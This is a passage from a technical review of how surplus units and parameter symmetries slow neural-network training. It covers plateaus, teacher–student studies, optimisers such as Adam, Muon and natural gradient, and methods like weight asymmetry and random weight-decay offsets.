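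Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, made the best-known case that the saving in steps can outweigh the extra time each step takes. They trained transformers of many widths and depths to fill in missing words, on a corpus of 3.4 billion words. Larger models reached a given validation error in fewer steps and usually in less elapsed time. The time per step grew more slowly than the amount of arithmetic, because moving data in memory usually limits hardware speed more than arithmetic does.

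At the largest sizes, making a model bigger no longer reduced training time. In a translation task, a six-layer model of width 2,048 improved faster per step than one of width 1,024 but more slowly per hour. The benefit of size also depended on having plenty of data. With 5% of the corpus, the largest models trained no faster than smaller ones, and with 1% they did worse because they overfitted.

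These results don't isolate the effect of redundancy. Li and colleagues remark that the difficulty in their task was fitting the data at all. Extra units probably add functions that such a model needs, so a larger model may learn faster simply because it is less short of capacity.

Recent measurements on small language models show that the answer can change during training. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports the final loss on unseen text for separate runs that repeat a Wikipedia-based dataset different numbers of times. Using a model's parameters multiplied by its passes through the data as a rough measure of computation, the runs compare as follows.

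| Computation (million parameters × passes) | Loss, 35 million parameters | Loss, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| about 400 | 3.229 (12 passes) | 3.330 (8 passes) |
| about 800 | 3.005 (24 passes) | 3.014 (16 passes) |
| about 1,200 | 2.941 (36 passes) | 2.930 (24 passes) |
| about 1,600 | 2.927 (48 passes) | 2.910 (32 passes) |

The larger model always needs fewer passes to reach a similar loss. For the same amount of computation, its loss is higher than the smaller model's when the budget is small and lower when the budget is large. The differences at large budgets are small, but they are several times the spread between random seeds.

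With a fixed dataset, larger models also start to overfit sooner. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Models of five sizes, from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, reached their lowest loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 passes through the data. The largest needed about a quarter as many passes as the smallest but nearly four times the computation. Because the models reach different minimum losses, these figures show when each one stops improving, not how fast it reaches a given loss.

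Larger models don't always need fewer steps. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, describes training two of them to give similar representations to texts with related meanings. The 160-million-parameter model left its initial plateau after about 2,000 steps, and the 560-million-parameter model after about 3,000. After 113 minutes of computation, the smaller model had an accuracy of about 0.96 and the larger one 0.87, though the larger one finished ahead. The larger model's representations were less separated at the start of this stage, which may explain its longer plateau, and the report warns against generalising from the result.

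*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that a model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss as the batch size grows, down to a minimum number of steps. Li and colleagues found that increasing the batch beyond a certain size saved steps but little time. Comparing the step counts of different widths therefore means little unless the batch size is the same for every width or tuned for each one.

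### Width barely shortens some plateaus

Surplus units might save steps by shortening the early plateau. Two studies of networks with quadratic units, σ(z) = z², found that the surplus units help only a little.

*Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies a teacher with one quadratic unit and a student that averages the outputs of p such units, trained on one new example per step. With d inputs, a random student unit starts almost at right angles to the teacher, with an overlap of about 1/√d. The loss there is flat in nearly every direction, and training has to amplify the overlap until it is no longer small. The number of steps this takes grows as d log d at every width.

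Width changes only the constant in front. With fixed outgoing weights and the best learning rate for each width, their formula makes the number of steps proportional to

1 + 1/p + 4/p² + Δ/2

where Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels. (This leaves out a small effect of width inside the logarithm.) Without noise the expression is 6 for one unit, 2.5 for two, 1.5 for four and 1 for infinitely many, so the largest possible saving is sixfold. With Δ = 1 it is about 4.3-fold, and it disappears as the noise grows.

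Each step takes p times as much arithmetic for a student with p units as for a student with one. Without noise, a four-unit student needs a quarter of the steps, so it uses about the same computation as a one-unit student. Larger students need more computation, but they still need less data than a one-unit student because they take fewer steps and each step uses a new example.

The wide student needs fewer steps because averaging over more units damps the noise from single examples, which lets it use a higher learning rate. In the limit of small steps, the overlaps grow exponentially at the same rate at every width, once the learning rate is scaled with width. In simulations with 20 and 50 units, also training the outgoing weights hardly changed the escape time, although it changed what happened afterwards.

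Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, extended the analysis to teachers with several units. They found numerically that the best learning rate grows in proportion to the student's width p. With that scaling, the escape from the plateau is exponential, with a time constant of p*/16 that depends on the teacher's width p* but not on the student's. For a three-unit teacher and starting overlaps of about 0.01, their formula implies that an infinitely wide student removes the first 10% of the plateau loss only about 8% sooner than a three-unit student.

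The height of the plateau does depend on width. Before any unit has found the teacher, the student can still lower its loss by adjusting the lengths of its weight vectors, which brings the loss to

1 + 2/p* − p/(p + 2).

With a three-unit teacher, the loss plateaus at 1.07 for a three-unit student and at 0.70 for a 60-unit student. If the target loss is 0.75, the 60-unit student reaches it before its plateau starts, while the three-unit student first has to escape its plateau. If the target is 0.1, both have to escape, and the 60-unit student reaches it only slightly sooner.

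Surplus units also create flat directions at the end of training. For N inputs, a teacher with p* units and a student with p units, Bocchi and colleagues count (N − p*)(p − p*) zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at a solution that the network's symmetries don't explain. With 10,000 inputs, a three-unit teacher and a six-unit student, there are 29,991. They correspond to the surplus columns in matrix factorisation, along which the loss rises only quartically. In this model, extra units shorten the plateau slightly but can greatly slow the final approach to the solution.

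### Why the teacher–student studies disagree

Xu and Du found that any surplus neurons slow learning of a one-neuron teacher, while Sareen and colleagues found that surplus neurons speed up learning of an eight-neuron teacher. Both studies use unlimited Gaussian inputs, so the data don't explain the difference. The optimiser doesn't explain it either, since the trend in Sareen and colleagues' experiments appears with both SGD and Adam.

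Whether the wider network gets there first depends strongly on the target loss. Xu and Du's gradient formula allows a rough comparison of one ReLU unit with a symmetric pair, both learning a teacher of length 1. Suppose every unit starts with length α at right angles to the teacher. The single unit's loss falls as about ¼e^(−t). The two units of the pair lengthen together and close the gap twice as fast, so at first their loss falls as ¼e^(−2t). Later, the pair's loss comes mainly from the angle θ between each unit and the teacher, and is about θ³/(6π), with 1/θ = 1/(4α) + t/π.

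| Loss to reach | Time, one unit | Time, pair with α = 0.01 | Time, pair with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 | 4.3 | 24 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 17 | 470 | 540 |

The curves cross at a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for α = 0.01 and about 6 × 10⁻⁴ for α = 0.1. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, where Sareen and colleagues stopped, the pair is twice as fast as the single unit for α = 0.01 and nearly three times slower for α = 0.1. An experiment on Xu and Du's problem could therefore show either the pair or the single unit to be faster, depending on the stopping loss and the starting scale α.

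The pair starts fast because its effective learning rate is higher. The student sums its units' outputs, so two units that move together change the output twice as much per step. A single unit with a doubled learning rate starts just as fast and has no slow tail, so the pair is never ahead once both learning rates are tuned. The maximal update parametrisation removes most of this effect from Sareen and colleagues' small networks. Their convolutional networks used a standard parametrisation and the same Adam learning rate at every width, so part of their gain from width may come from larger effective steps.

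With tuned learning rates, a wider student can reach a given loss first only if something else delays the exact one. Suppose the exact student's loss begins to fall after a time D, as ¼e^(−(t−D)), while the wider student, the pair, starts at once with α = 0.01. The exact student overtakes soon after its wait ends, so the pair is first only to losses above the point where the curves cross. For D = 100 they cross at time 114 and a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and for D = 1,000 at time 1,019 and a loss of about 10⁻⁹. For long waits the crossing loss is roughly 1.6/D³. With the 1/t² tail of smooth units, it would fall as 1/D².

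If the exact student is in a bad minimum, D is infinite and the curves never cross. This can't happen to a single ReLU student in Xu and Du's setting, which has no bad minimum, but students of larger teachers often have one. Sandbrink and colleagues trained exactly parametrised students on teachers with two inputs and 2 to 16 units, and the students succeeded less often as the teacher grew. With four-unit teachers, they succeeded more often as the number of inputs rose from 2 to 16. For an eight-unit teacher with eight inputs, the number of units should therefore make the problem harder, while the number of inputs should make it easier.

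In Sareen and colleagues' experiments, a student network that got stuck above the loss threshold would have kept training for up to 5,000 epochs with Adam. With SGD, it would have stopped after 20,000 consecutive epochs without improvement or 50,000 epochs in total, whichever came first. Unless they excluded such runs, their average step count mixes slow runs with failed ones. Reporting the success rate at each width, along with the step counts of successful runs, would separate the two.

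A single neuron can be hard to learn when the problem is less idealised. When Sandbrink and colleagues trained a single ReLU student with a trainable bias and outgoing weight on a finite dataset, no student whose outgoing weight started with the wrong sign matched the teacher. Adding a second unit raises the chance that at least one has the right sign from ½ to ¾, although any unit with the wrong sign must then stop contributing to the error. Xu and Du's student avoids this failure because its outgoing weights are fixed at 1.

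The slow tail also depends on the target having a sharp boundary between what the student must learn and what it can ignore. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed the matrix problem XXᵀ ≈ A when A has some negative eigenvalues, as a noisy target does. XXᵀ can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue, so gradient flow shrinks surplus weight in that direction at a rate proportional to the weight. Convergence is then exponential even with surplus columns, at a rate limited by the eigenvalues closest to zero.

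In very large matrices the eigenvalues crowd together and some lie arbitrarily close to zero, so convergence becomes a power law again. Martin and colleagues prove that the squared distance to the final matrix then falls as 1/t³ if X has more columns than A has positive eigenvalues, but only as 1/t if it has fewer. Both powers come from multiplying the share of directions that are still unsettled by the squared error each contributes. After time t, the unsettled directions are those whose eigenvalues lie within about 1/t of a boundary, and their share is proportional to 1/t. With enough columns the boundary is at zero, so each unsettled direction contributes a squared error of about 1/t². With too few columns, the boundary separates the eigenvalues the student keeps from those it must drop. These eigenvalues aren't small, so each unsettled direction contributes a squared error that doesn't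 shrink with time.

A network that is too narrow for its target can converge more slowly than one with surplus width, even late in training. Xu and Du compared a network of exactly sufficient width with a wider one, but when two widths are compared on language or photographs, both networks may be too narrow.

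## Can the choice of optimiser undo the slow-down?

The 1/t² and 1/t³ lower bounds apply to gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Its steps are proportional to the gradient, and in a quartic direction the gradient shrinks as the cube of the remaining distance. An optimiser that takes longer steps than this when the gradient is small can converge much faster.

### Many short steps and one long one

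Polyak's rule sets the learning rate to (L − L*)/‖∇L‖², where L* is the minimum loss. For the loss ¼x⁴ this is 1/(4x²), so each step takes x to x − x³/(4x²) = ¾x. Starting from x = 1, the loss falls below 10⁻¹² in 23 steps. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 needs about 2.5 million steps.

A network also has ordinary curved directions, where a long step overshoots the minimum. In the 2 × 2 matrix example with a surplus column, the loss is b² + ½(b² + c²)². If c = 0.01 and b is negligible, Polyak's rule gives a learning rate of 1,250. The step shrinks c by a quarter but makes b about 2,500 times larger.

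Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, solve this by alternating the two kinds of step. They prove that any smooth function with at least fourth-power growth around its minimum has a ravine, a surface through the minimum along which the function grows slowly and away from which it grows at least quadratically. In the matrix example, the ravine is the set b = 0. Short steps bring the weights back to the ravine, and a single Polyak step then moves them a long way along it.

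Suppose each short step in the matrix example halves b, and b must fall to a tenth of c³ before the next long step. That takes 13 short steps when c is 0.01 and 26 when c is 0.0001, so the number grows as log(1/c). The number of long steps needed to reach a distance ε grows as log(1/ε), so the total number of steps grows as log²(1/ε), which is the order that Davis and colleagues prove. With a fixed learning rate, the total is proportional to 1/ε².

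The theorem applies only when the method starts close to the solution. If the solutions form a surface, the Hessian must also have the same number of zero eigenvalues everywhere on it, which rules out points where two flat pieces cross. The theorem covers matrix problems with surplus columns and Xu and Du's problem with exactly two student units. In experiments with 100 inputs, the method converged almost linearly on both problems, while a fixed learning rate and Polyak's rule alone both gave sublinear convergence.

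*A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) gives a simpler argument for convex functions with a single minimiser. The argument does not use the ravine, and the algorithm uses a test instead of fixed blocks of short steps to decide when to take a long step. It computes L/‖∇L‖^(4/3), which equals ¼ everywhere on ¼x⁴ but goes to zero near the minimum of a quadratic. A large value therefore indicates that the quartic part dominates, and the algorithm takes a long step. This method needed 115 steps on the two-unit ReLU problem, against 320 for the original method, and 5,418 on an over-parametrised matrix problem, against 11,055. The theorem does not cover these results, because neither problem is convex or has a single minimiser.

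Both methods use the lowest possible loss, L*. L* is zero in a teacher–student problem, but nobody knows it for real data. A lower bound such as zero is enough if the algorithm keeps improving its estimate of L*, which adds another factor of log(1/ε).

### Adam lengthens its own steps

Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs no estimate of L*. For each weight it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g, updated as v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², and divides the weight's step by √v. (It also averages the gradient itself, with a constant β₁.)

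Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, prove that Adam converges linearly on the loss xᵏ/k for even k of at least 4. The reason is that v has a memory:

1. Near the solution g² shrinks so fast that it becomes negligible next to v, which then falls by a factor of β₂ per step.
2. The effective learning rate η/√v therefore grows by a factor of 1/√β₂ per step.
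3. Each step removes a fraction of x equal to the effective learning rate times x^(k−2). This fraction stays constant if x^(k−2) shrinks by √β₂ per step.

The ratio of successive values of x tends to β₂^(1/(2(k−2))). When the loss is quartic and β₂ = 0.999, it shrinks by 0.1% per step, so it takes about 2,300 steps to fall tenfold. Momentum without the division by √v does not change the sublinear rate.

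The proof assumes exact gradients and omits ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Once √v falls below ε, the effective learning rate stops growing and convergence becomes sublinear again. This hardly matters in practice, because with a learning rate of 0.001, β₂ = 0.999 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, it happens at a loss of about 10⁻¹⁸.

Curved directions cause more trouble because on ½x² the growing learning rate eventually makes the steps overshoot, and the loss spikes. Bai and colleagues found such spikes when they combined quadratic and quartic terms, although Adam still made much faster progress than gradient descent. Lowering the learning rate over time reduces the spikes.

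They also suggest that degeneracy explains why Adam's advantage is larger for transformers than for convolutional networks, since they measured more eigenvalues near zero in transformers. However, the number of near-zero eigenvalues is weak evidence of slow directions.

### Preconditioning the surplus columns

An optimiser can also supply preconditioning itself, by multiplying the gradient by a suitable matrix. For the problem of fitting XXᵀ to M, Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2025), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, a paper first presented in 2021, use the update

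X ← X − η∇L(X)(XᵀX + dI)⁻¹

where d is a damping constant and I the identity matrix. They treat a surplus column as an extreme case of bad conditioning, since it has to match an eigenvalue of zero.

In the 2 × 2 example with b = 0, the gradient for c is 2c³ and the matching entry of XᵀX is c². If d equals the current error, which is also c², the update divides 2c³ by c² + d = 2c². Each step then multiplies c by 1 − η, so convergence is linear.

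The damping d has to track the error. If d is much larger, the method reduces to plain gradient descent. With d = 0, it is the earlier ScaledGD method, which works well with the exact number of columns but behaves erratically with surplus ones. In the 2 × 2 example, a small error b makes ScaledGD move the top right entry of X by 2ηb/c, which can be very large when c is tiny.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, near the solution, any d within a constant factor of the error gives linear convergence at a rate that depends on neither the surplus nor the conditioning of M. Without noise, d can be the square root of the loss. The extra computation is small because the matrix to invert has only as many rows as X has columns.

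### Unbalanced factors

Gradient descent itself can converge linearly if we replace X and Xᵀ with two separate matrices, F and G. The surplus error c² then becomes a product fg, as in the earlier two-weight network with a target of 0, where equal starting weights gave a slow tail and unequal ones gave exponential convergence.

Xiong and colleagues start F at a small scale α and G at α/3, and prove that the squared error falls as e^(−Cα²t) for some constant C. The rate depends on the starting scale because the imbalance f² − g² determines it and hardly changes during training. For α = 0.01, the gradient-flow equations give these times for shrinking the surplus part of the squared error:

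| Reduction in squared error | XXᵀ | FGᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5,400 | 12,000 |
| 10⁴-fold | 250,000 | 51,000 |
| 10⁸-fold | 25 million | 100,000 |

The unbalanced factors are slower at first and pull ahead only after a roughly 150-fold reduction. Starting smaller lowers the error at which the tail begins but makes the tail slower.

Xiong and colleagues remove the dependence on α with one extra operation. Once the weights are near a solution, they multiply F by a matrix and G by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, which leaves FGᵀ unchanged but makes the imbalance much larger than α². This requires a smaller learning rate, because unbalanced factors have larger curvature.

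### Jumping along a symmetry

That operation is a form of teleportation, which moves the weights to a different point with the same loss and then resumes ordinary training. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) use the network's parameter symmetries to find such points. They report faster convergence for gradient descent and for AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, on test functions, regression with multi-layer networks and handwritten digit classification.

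*Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) describes the usual criterion, which is to choose the point with the longest gradient, because with a small enough learning rate η, a step lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇L‖². But the curvature can also change from point to point. In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the points (0.71, 0.71) and (5, 0.1) both have uv ≈ 0.5. The squared gradient is 25 times larger at the second point, but the curvature is 50 times larger, so the safe learning rate falls by more than the squared gradient grows. Moving to the second point helps only if the learning rate was already well below its limit.

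Sometimes it is better to jump towards balance. In the earlier three-weight example, moving from near (10, 0.1) to near (1, 1) cut the number of steps from 110 to two. So weights that fit the target tend to benefit from balance, while surplus weights benefit from imbalance, and a criterion based on the gradient alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of weight.

### Natural gradient

Plain gradient descent measures the length of a step by how far the weights move. Natural gradient descent measures it by how much the network's output distribution changes. Its update is

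w ← w − ηG⁻¹∇L

where G is the Fisher information matrix. For a network with one output f and Gaussian output noise of variance 1, G = ⟨∇f ∇fᵀ⟩, the average over inputs of the products of the output's derivatives.

A single surplus weight c illustrates the effect on convergence near the minimum. If f = c² and the target is 0, then ∇L = 2c³ and G = 4c², so the update subtracts ηG⁻¹∇L = ηc/2. Each step therefore multiplies c by 1 − η/2, and convergence is linear.

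Natural gradient removes plateaus in the same way. Under gradient flow, the network uvsx with all three weights at 0.001 stays on a plateau for about 1,000 units of time. Under natural gradient flow, its output approaches the target as 1 − e^(−t) without a plateau, whatever the depth. G is singular here because rescaling the weights against one another leaves the output unchanged. A generalised inverse handles this by ignoring such directions. According to *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022), the result still follows the true natural gradient under certain conditions, but not in general at singular points.

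In the same example, the weights start out moving at a speed of about 577,000, so even a learning rate of 0.001 would move them hundreds of units in the first step.

Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, suggested that plateaus might disappear or become less serious under natural gradient. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, tested this with a student network of two hidden units learning from a teacher network of two. Under gradient descent, the plateau's length grew roughly as 1/φ³, where φ is the angle between the teacher's units, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long. Under natural gradient with a small learning rate, there was almost no plateau at any angle they tried.

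They also calculated how fast the angle θ between the student's units opens near the saddle where the units coincide. Under gradient descent, the speed is proportional to θ sin²φ, which vanishes as the units merge. Under natural gradient, it is 2η tan²(φ/2)/θ, which grows without limit, so the saddle repels the student. This happens because G⁻¹ becomes very large as the units merge, which makes up for the vanishing gradient. But G is singular where the units coincide, so G⁻¹ doesn't exist there, and a finite step taken too close to that point can go badly wrong. The method is therefore least reliable near the point where it helps most.

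### Do better coordinates help?

If natural gradient can remove the slow-down, the slow-down must depend partly on how one describes the weights. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models*, Esser and Nielsen (2026) describe a pair of units by the weights of one unit and the differences between the two units' weights. They state that plain gradient descent then converges linearly, even when the target needs only one unit.

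This can't be right in general, because their change of coordinates is linear and invertible. The Hessian at the solution has the same number of zero eigenvalues as before, and the loss still rises quartically in the direction that separates the copies. A nonlinear change can work. For example, setting s = c² turns ½c⁴ into ½s². Their mixture experiments lasted 150 steps, which is short for telling a power law from a slow exponential.

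### From small problems to large networks

A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so exact natural gradient is impractical. In *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, Amari and colleagues (2018) prove that when the weights are random, the entries linking different units are small. Dropping those entries leaves a separate small block for each unit, which can be inverted with an explicit formula given in the paper. They report that this unit-wise version learns effectively with little computation.

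But the theorem concerns random weights, and the weights of units that nearly coincide are far from random. The entries linking such units are almost as large as those within each block, and dropping these entries removes the amplification that separates the units. Unit-wise natural gradient should still help a unit with a tiny outgoing weight a, because its block shrinks as a² while its gradient shrinks only as a. It probably helps much less when units overlap.

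Muon, a newer optimiser, takes the gradient for a whole weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. Directions with a tiny gradient then move about as far in each step as directions with a large one. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a roughly twofold gain in training efficiency over AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on language models with billions of parameters.

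They prove that Muon without the averaging converges linearly when fitting UUᵀ to a matrix, with or without surplus columns in U and regardless of conditioning. The proof requires suitable starting weights and a learning rate that shrinks by a constant factor ρ at every step. The learning rate alone sets the length of each step, so the method behaves much like a binary search, in that it may overshoot the target and then correct with smaller steps. ρ must be at least ½ because otherwise the remaining steps might not add up to the remaining distance. With ρ = 0.9 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, 159 steps guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶ when U has at least as many columns as rows.

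Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, found less favourable results for Muon when they tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. On well-conditioned, exactly parametrised 100 × 100 problems, gradient descent reached a loss of about 10⁻¹³ and Muon about 10⁻⁸. AdamW beat Muon at every level of conditioning. They ran Muon with averaging and lowered its learning rate only when progress stalled, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that much of the proved speed comes from the shrinking learning-rate schedule.

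Another of their experiments, which fitted two factors to 2,000 known entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 4, shows how the surplus matters. The table gives the best final loss after at most 3,000 steps.

| Columns per factor | Weights | Gradient descent | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
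| 100 | 20,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Adding one surplus column made gradient descent's final loss over 1,000 times higher but hardly affected Muon's. With 100 columns, even gradient descent did well, probably because the model then has ten times as many weights as known entries, which makes it over-parametrised relative to the data as well.

### Noise

Most of these results assume exact gradients, whereas large networks train on small random batches, and the resulting noise interferes with each remedy. Adam's learning rate grows only while v keeps falling, and v can't fall much below the variance of the noise. Natural gradient divides by the Fisher matrix, so it multiplies the gradient noise by a million in a direction where that matrix has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶. Polyak's rule becomes unreliable when the loss and gradient come from one batch. Bai and colleagues leave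 random batches to future work.

Noise in the data is easier to handle. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with noisy measurements and suitable damping, their preconditioned method reaches the same error as plain gradient descent, up to logarithmic factors, but converges linearly instead of sublinearly. In the balanced mixture with 10,000 data points, plain EM reaches its limit after roughly 100 steps, so a linearly convergent method could save at most those 100 steps.

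Language models trained on real text don't get close enough to an exact solution for the final, sublinear phase of convergence to matter. Muon's gains on these models more likely come from evening out progress between strong and weak directions earlier in training, which would help with or without surplus units.

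## What does removing redundancy cost in capacity and generalisation?

A better optimiser crosses degenerate regions faster but leaves them in place. Changing the network or its loss can remove them instead. Ideally such a change would raise effective capacity (what the network can reach by small changes to its weights) near a singularity without shrinking expressive capacity (what it could compute with any weights). Five ways of reducing degeneracy compare as follows:

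| Change | Expressive capacity | Effective capacity near a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer units | Shrinks | Never rises |
| Fixing some weights | Shrinks, slightly if few are fixed | Rises if the inputs vary in many directions |
| Small random offset in the weight penalty | Unchanged | Rises, sometimes only a little |
| Perpendicular incoming weights | Shrinks | Rises |
| Training the products of attention matrices | Unchanged, or larger without a rank limit | Rises only where the matrices lose rank |

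### Fewer units

The simplest remedy is to use only as many units as the target needs, but this can't raise effective capacity. In a tanh network with ten inputs, one output and five units, two of which have merged, small changes to the merged pair's 22 weights alter the output in only 11 independent ways, one through σ(w·x) and ten through σ′(w·x)x, where w is the pair's shared input weight vector. The other three units add 33, for a total of 44, the same as in a four-unit network. Deleting one of the merged units therefore removes 11 flat directions but adds no new ways to change the output.

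If two useful units become identical during training, a four-unit network is left with only 33 independent directions, while a five-unit network still has 44.

### Fixing weights so that units differ

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, keep all the units but make them distinguishable. Their W-asymmetric networks fix a few of each unit's incoming weights during training, in a different pattern for each unit. Two units can no longer swap places, because the fixed weights don't move with them. Lim and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks whose fixed weights are zero. In practice, they found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than the trainable ones, for example with a standard deviation of 1 when the trainable weights start at about 0.03.

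They also prove that these networks remain universal approximators, provided that the number of fixed weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width. The fourth root of 10,000 is only 10, so the theorem covers wide networks in which each unit has few fixed weights. It doesn't show how much capacity a network of a given width loses.

In experiments, removing redundancy can substantially slow training and lower test accuracy. Standard residual networks reached 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 11 epochs on average, while the most asymmetric versions took up to 72. Across 10,000 networks of each kind, trained with varied settings, average test accuracy was 73.8% for the standard networks and 64.0% for the asymmetric ones.

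Yet the asymmetric networks' loss landscape looked simpler. Lim and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. It never rose for any of 300 asymmetric networks, but it rose somewhere for about 74% of 300 standard ones. A landscape can look simpler by this measure even when training takes longer.

The asymmetric networks also overfitted less. On a task with graph-structured data, standard networks reached 84.6% accuracy on training data and 71.6% on validation data, while W-asymmetric networks reached 70.7% and 70.1%. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 0.6 points only because the asymmetric networks fitted the training data less well, and their validation accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

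Asymmetry did speed up the training of Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single value for each. Lim and colleagues approximated that distribution with a Gaussian, which has one peak, whereas the true distribution has an equivalent peak for every reordering of the units. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard 16-layer network reached a test accuracy of 13.5%, barely better than guessing, while the asymmetric version reached 55.2%. With eight layers, the difference was less than one point. This suggests that the asymmetric network's large fixed weights helped partly by carrying signals through the layers, much as skip connections do.

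### Units that differ only in their weights

Units can compute the same functions even when different weights are fixed in each. If two inputs always have the same value, a unit whose weight on the first is fixed at zero can make up for it with its weight on the second, and so compute everything an unrestricted unit can. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that when inputs vary in only k directions, units with different fixed weights can often compute the same functions, differing only in how large their trainable weights must be to do so. A structurally asymmetric network can therefore have large families of nearly equivalent solutions.

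When the fixed weights are large, the distance between two units' fixed weights keeps the units apart, but only distance in the k directions counts. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, for m units, the smallest distance in these directions is at least of order √k·m^(−2/k), relative to the size of the fixed weights. With 64 units, this lower bound is about 0.02 for k = 2 and 4.4 for k = 32, ignoring constants.

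To test the prediction, they trained pairs of 64-unit networks from different random starts and averaged the weights of each pair. The average works well only if each unit takes on the same role in both runs. Averaging lowered training accuracy by 46 percentage points for k = 2, 16 for k = 8 and 6 for k = 32. In a separate test on handwritten digits, networks whose fixed weights were zero interpolated badly, like standard networks, although Lim and colleagues' theorem covers that case.

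Large fixed weights separate the units, but the trainable weights then make only small corrections to random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this regime can't approximate certain targets well. This limitation resembles that of lazy training in very wide networks, and it may explain why Lim and colleagues' most asymmetric networks learned so slowly.

### Why an intermediate bias penalty should work best

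Orhan and Pitkow gave each unit a random bias target. Because a bias is a single number, the targets soon become crowded as units are added. With 128 targets and a standard deviation of 0.96, neighbours near the middle differ by only about 0.02. Lim and colleagues found that fixing the biases doesn't remove the symmetry effectively, and Bürgin and colleagues suggest that this crowding is the reason.

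Targets with a larger mean and spread would move the units further from elimination and overlap. But Orhan and Pitkow expected very large targets to conflict with the network's task of classifying images, so they predicted that intermediate values would work best.

Strong separation reduces the nonlinearity that gives a ReLU network its expressive capacity. If a unit's total input before the bias is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit is on for 50% of inputs with a bias of 0, for 82% with a bias of 0.91 and for 99.9% with a bias of 3. A ReLU that is always on is linear, and a network of such units computes a linear function however deep it is. With a bias of −3, the unit is almost always off. Orhan and Pitkow chose the mean, the spread and the penalty's strength by random search, and their comparisons don't test the predicted decline at large values.

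### A small random offset

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, change the loss instead of the network. They observe that many symmetries act like mirrors. Swapping two units, for instance, reflects weight space across the set of settings where the units are identical. The loss is the same on both sides, so at the mirror it has no slope towards either side, and training that starts there can't leave, as with cloned units. They prove that a network that starts on a mirror behaves throughout training like a model with fewer weights (11 fewer for two identical units with ten inputs and one output).

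Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, draws networks towards the mirrors. For example, setting weights of 3 and 1 both to their average, 2, lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 8. Ziyin and colleagues' method, *syre*, replaces the penalty γ‖θ‖² with γ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ is the vector of all the weights and θ₀ is a small random vector drawn once. They recommend entries about 1% as large as typical starting weights. Under mild conditions, the new loss almost surely has no mirror symmetry, and on every old mirror it has a slope of order γ times the size of θ₀. The weights can still take any value, so expressive capacity doesn't change.

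With γ = 0.01 and an offset of 0.001, that slope is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is enough to escape an ordinary saddle, where a small displacement grows exponentially. But if there is a local minimum on the mirror, with curvature κ across it, the slope only moves the minimum by about 2 × 10⁻⁵/κ, and the two units stay almost identical. The theorem shows that exact symmetry is removed, but some of the traps that symmetry created can survive in slightly shifted form.

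The method helped in several settings where collapse was already a problem:

- **Identical starting units.** Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits from starting points where some units were identical. Standard training stayed trapped under both SGD and Adam. With the offset, the number of identical units no longer affected the final loss.
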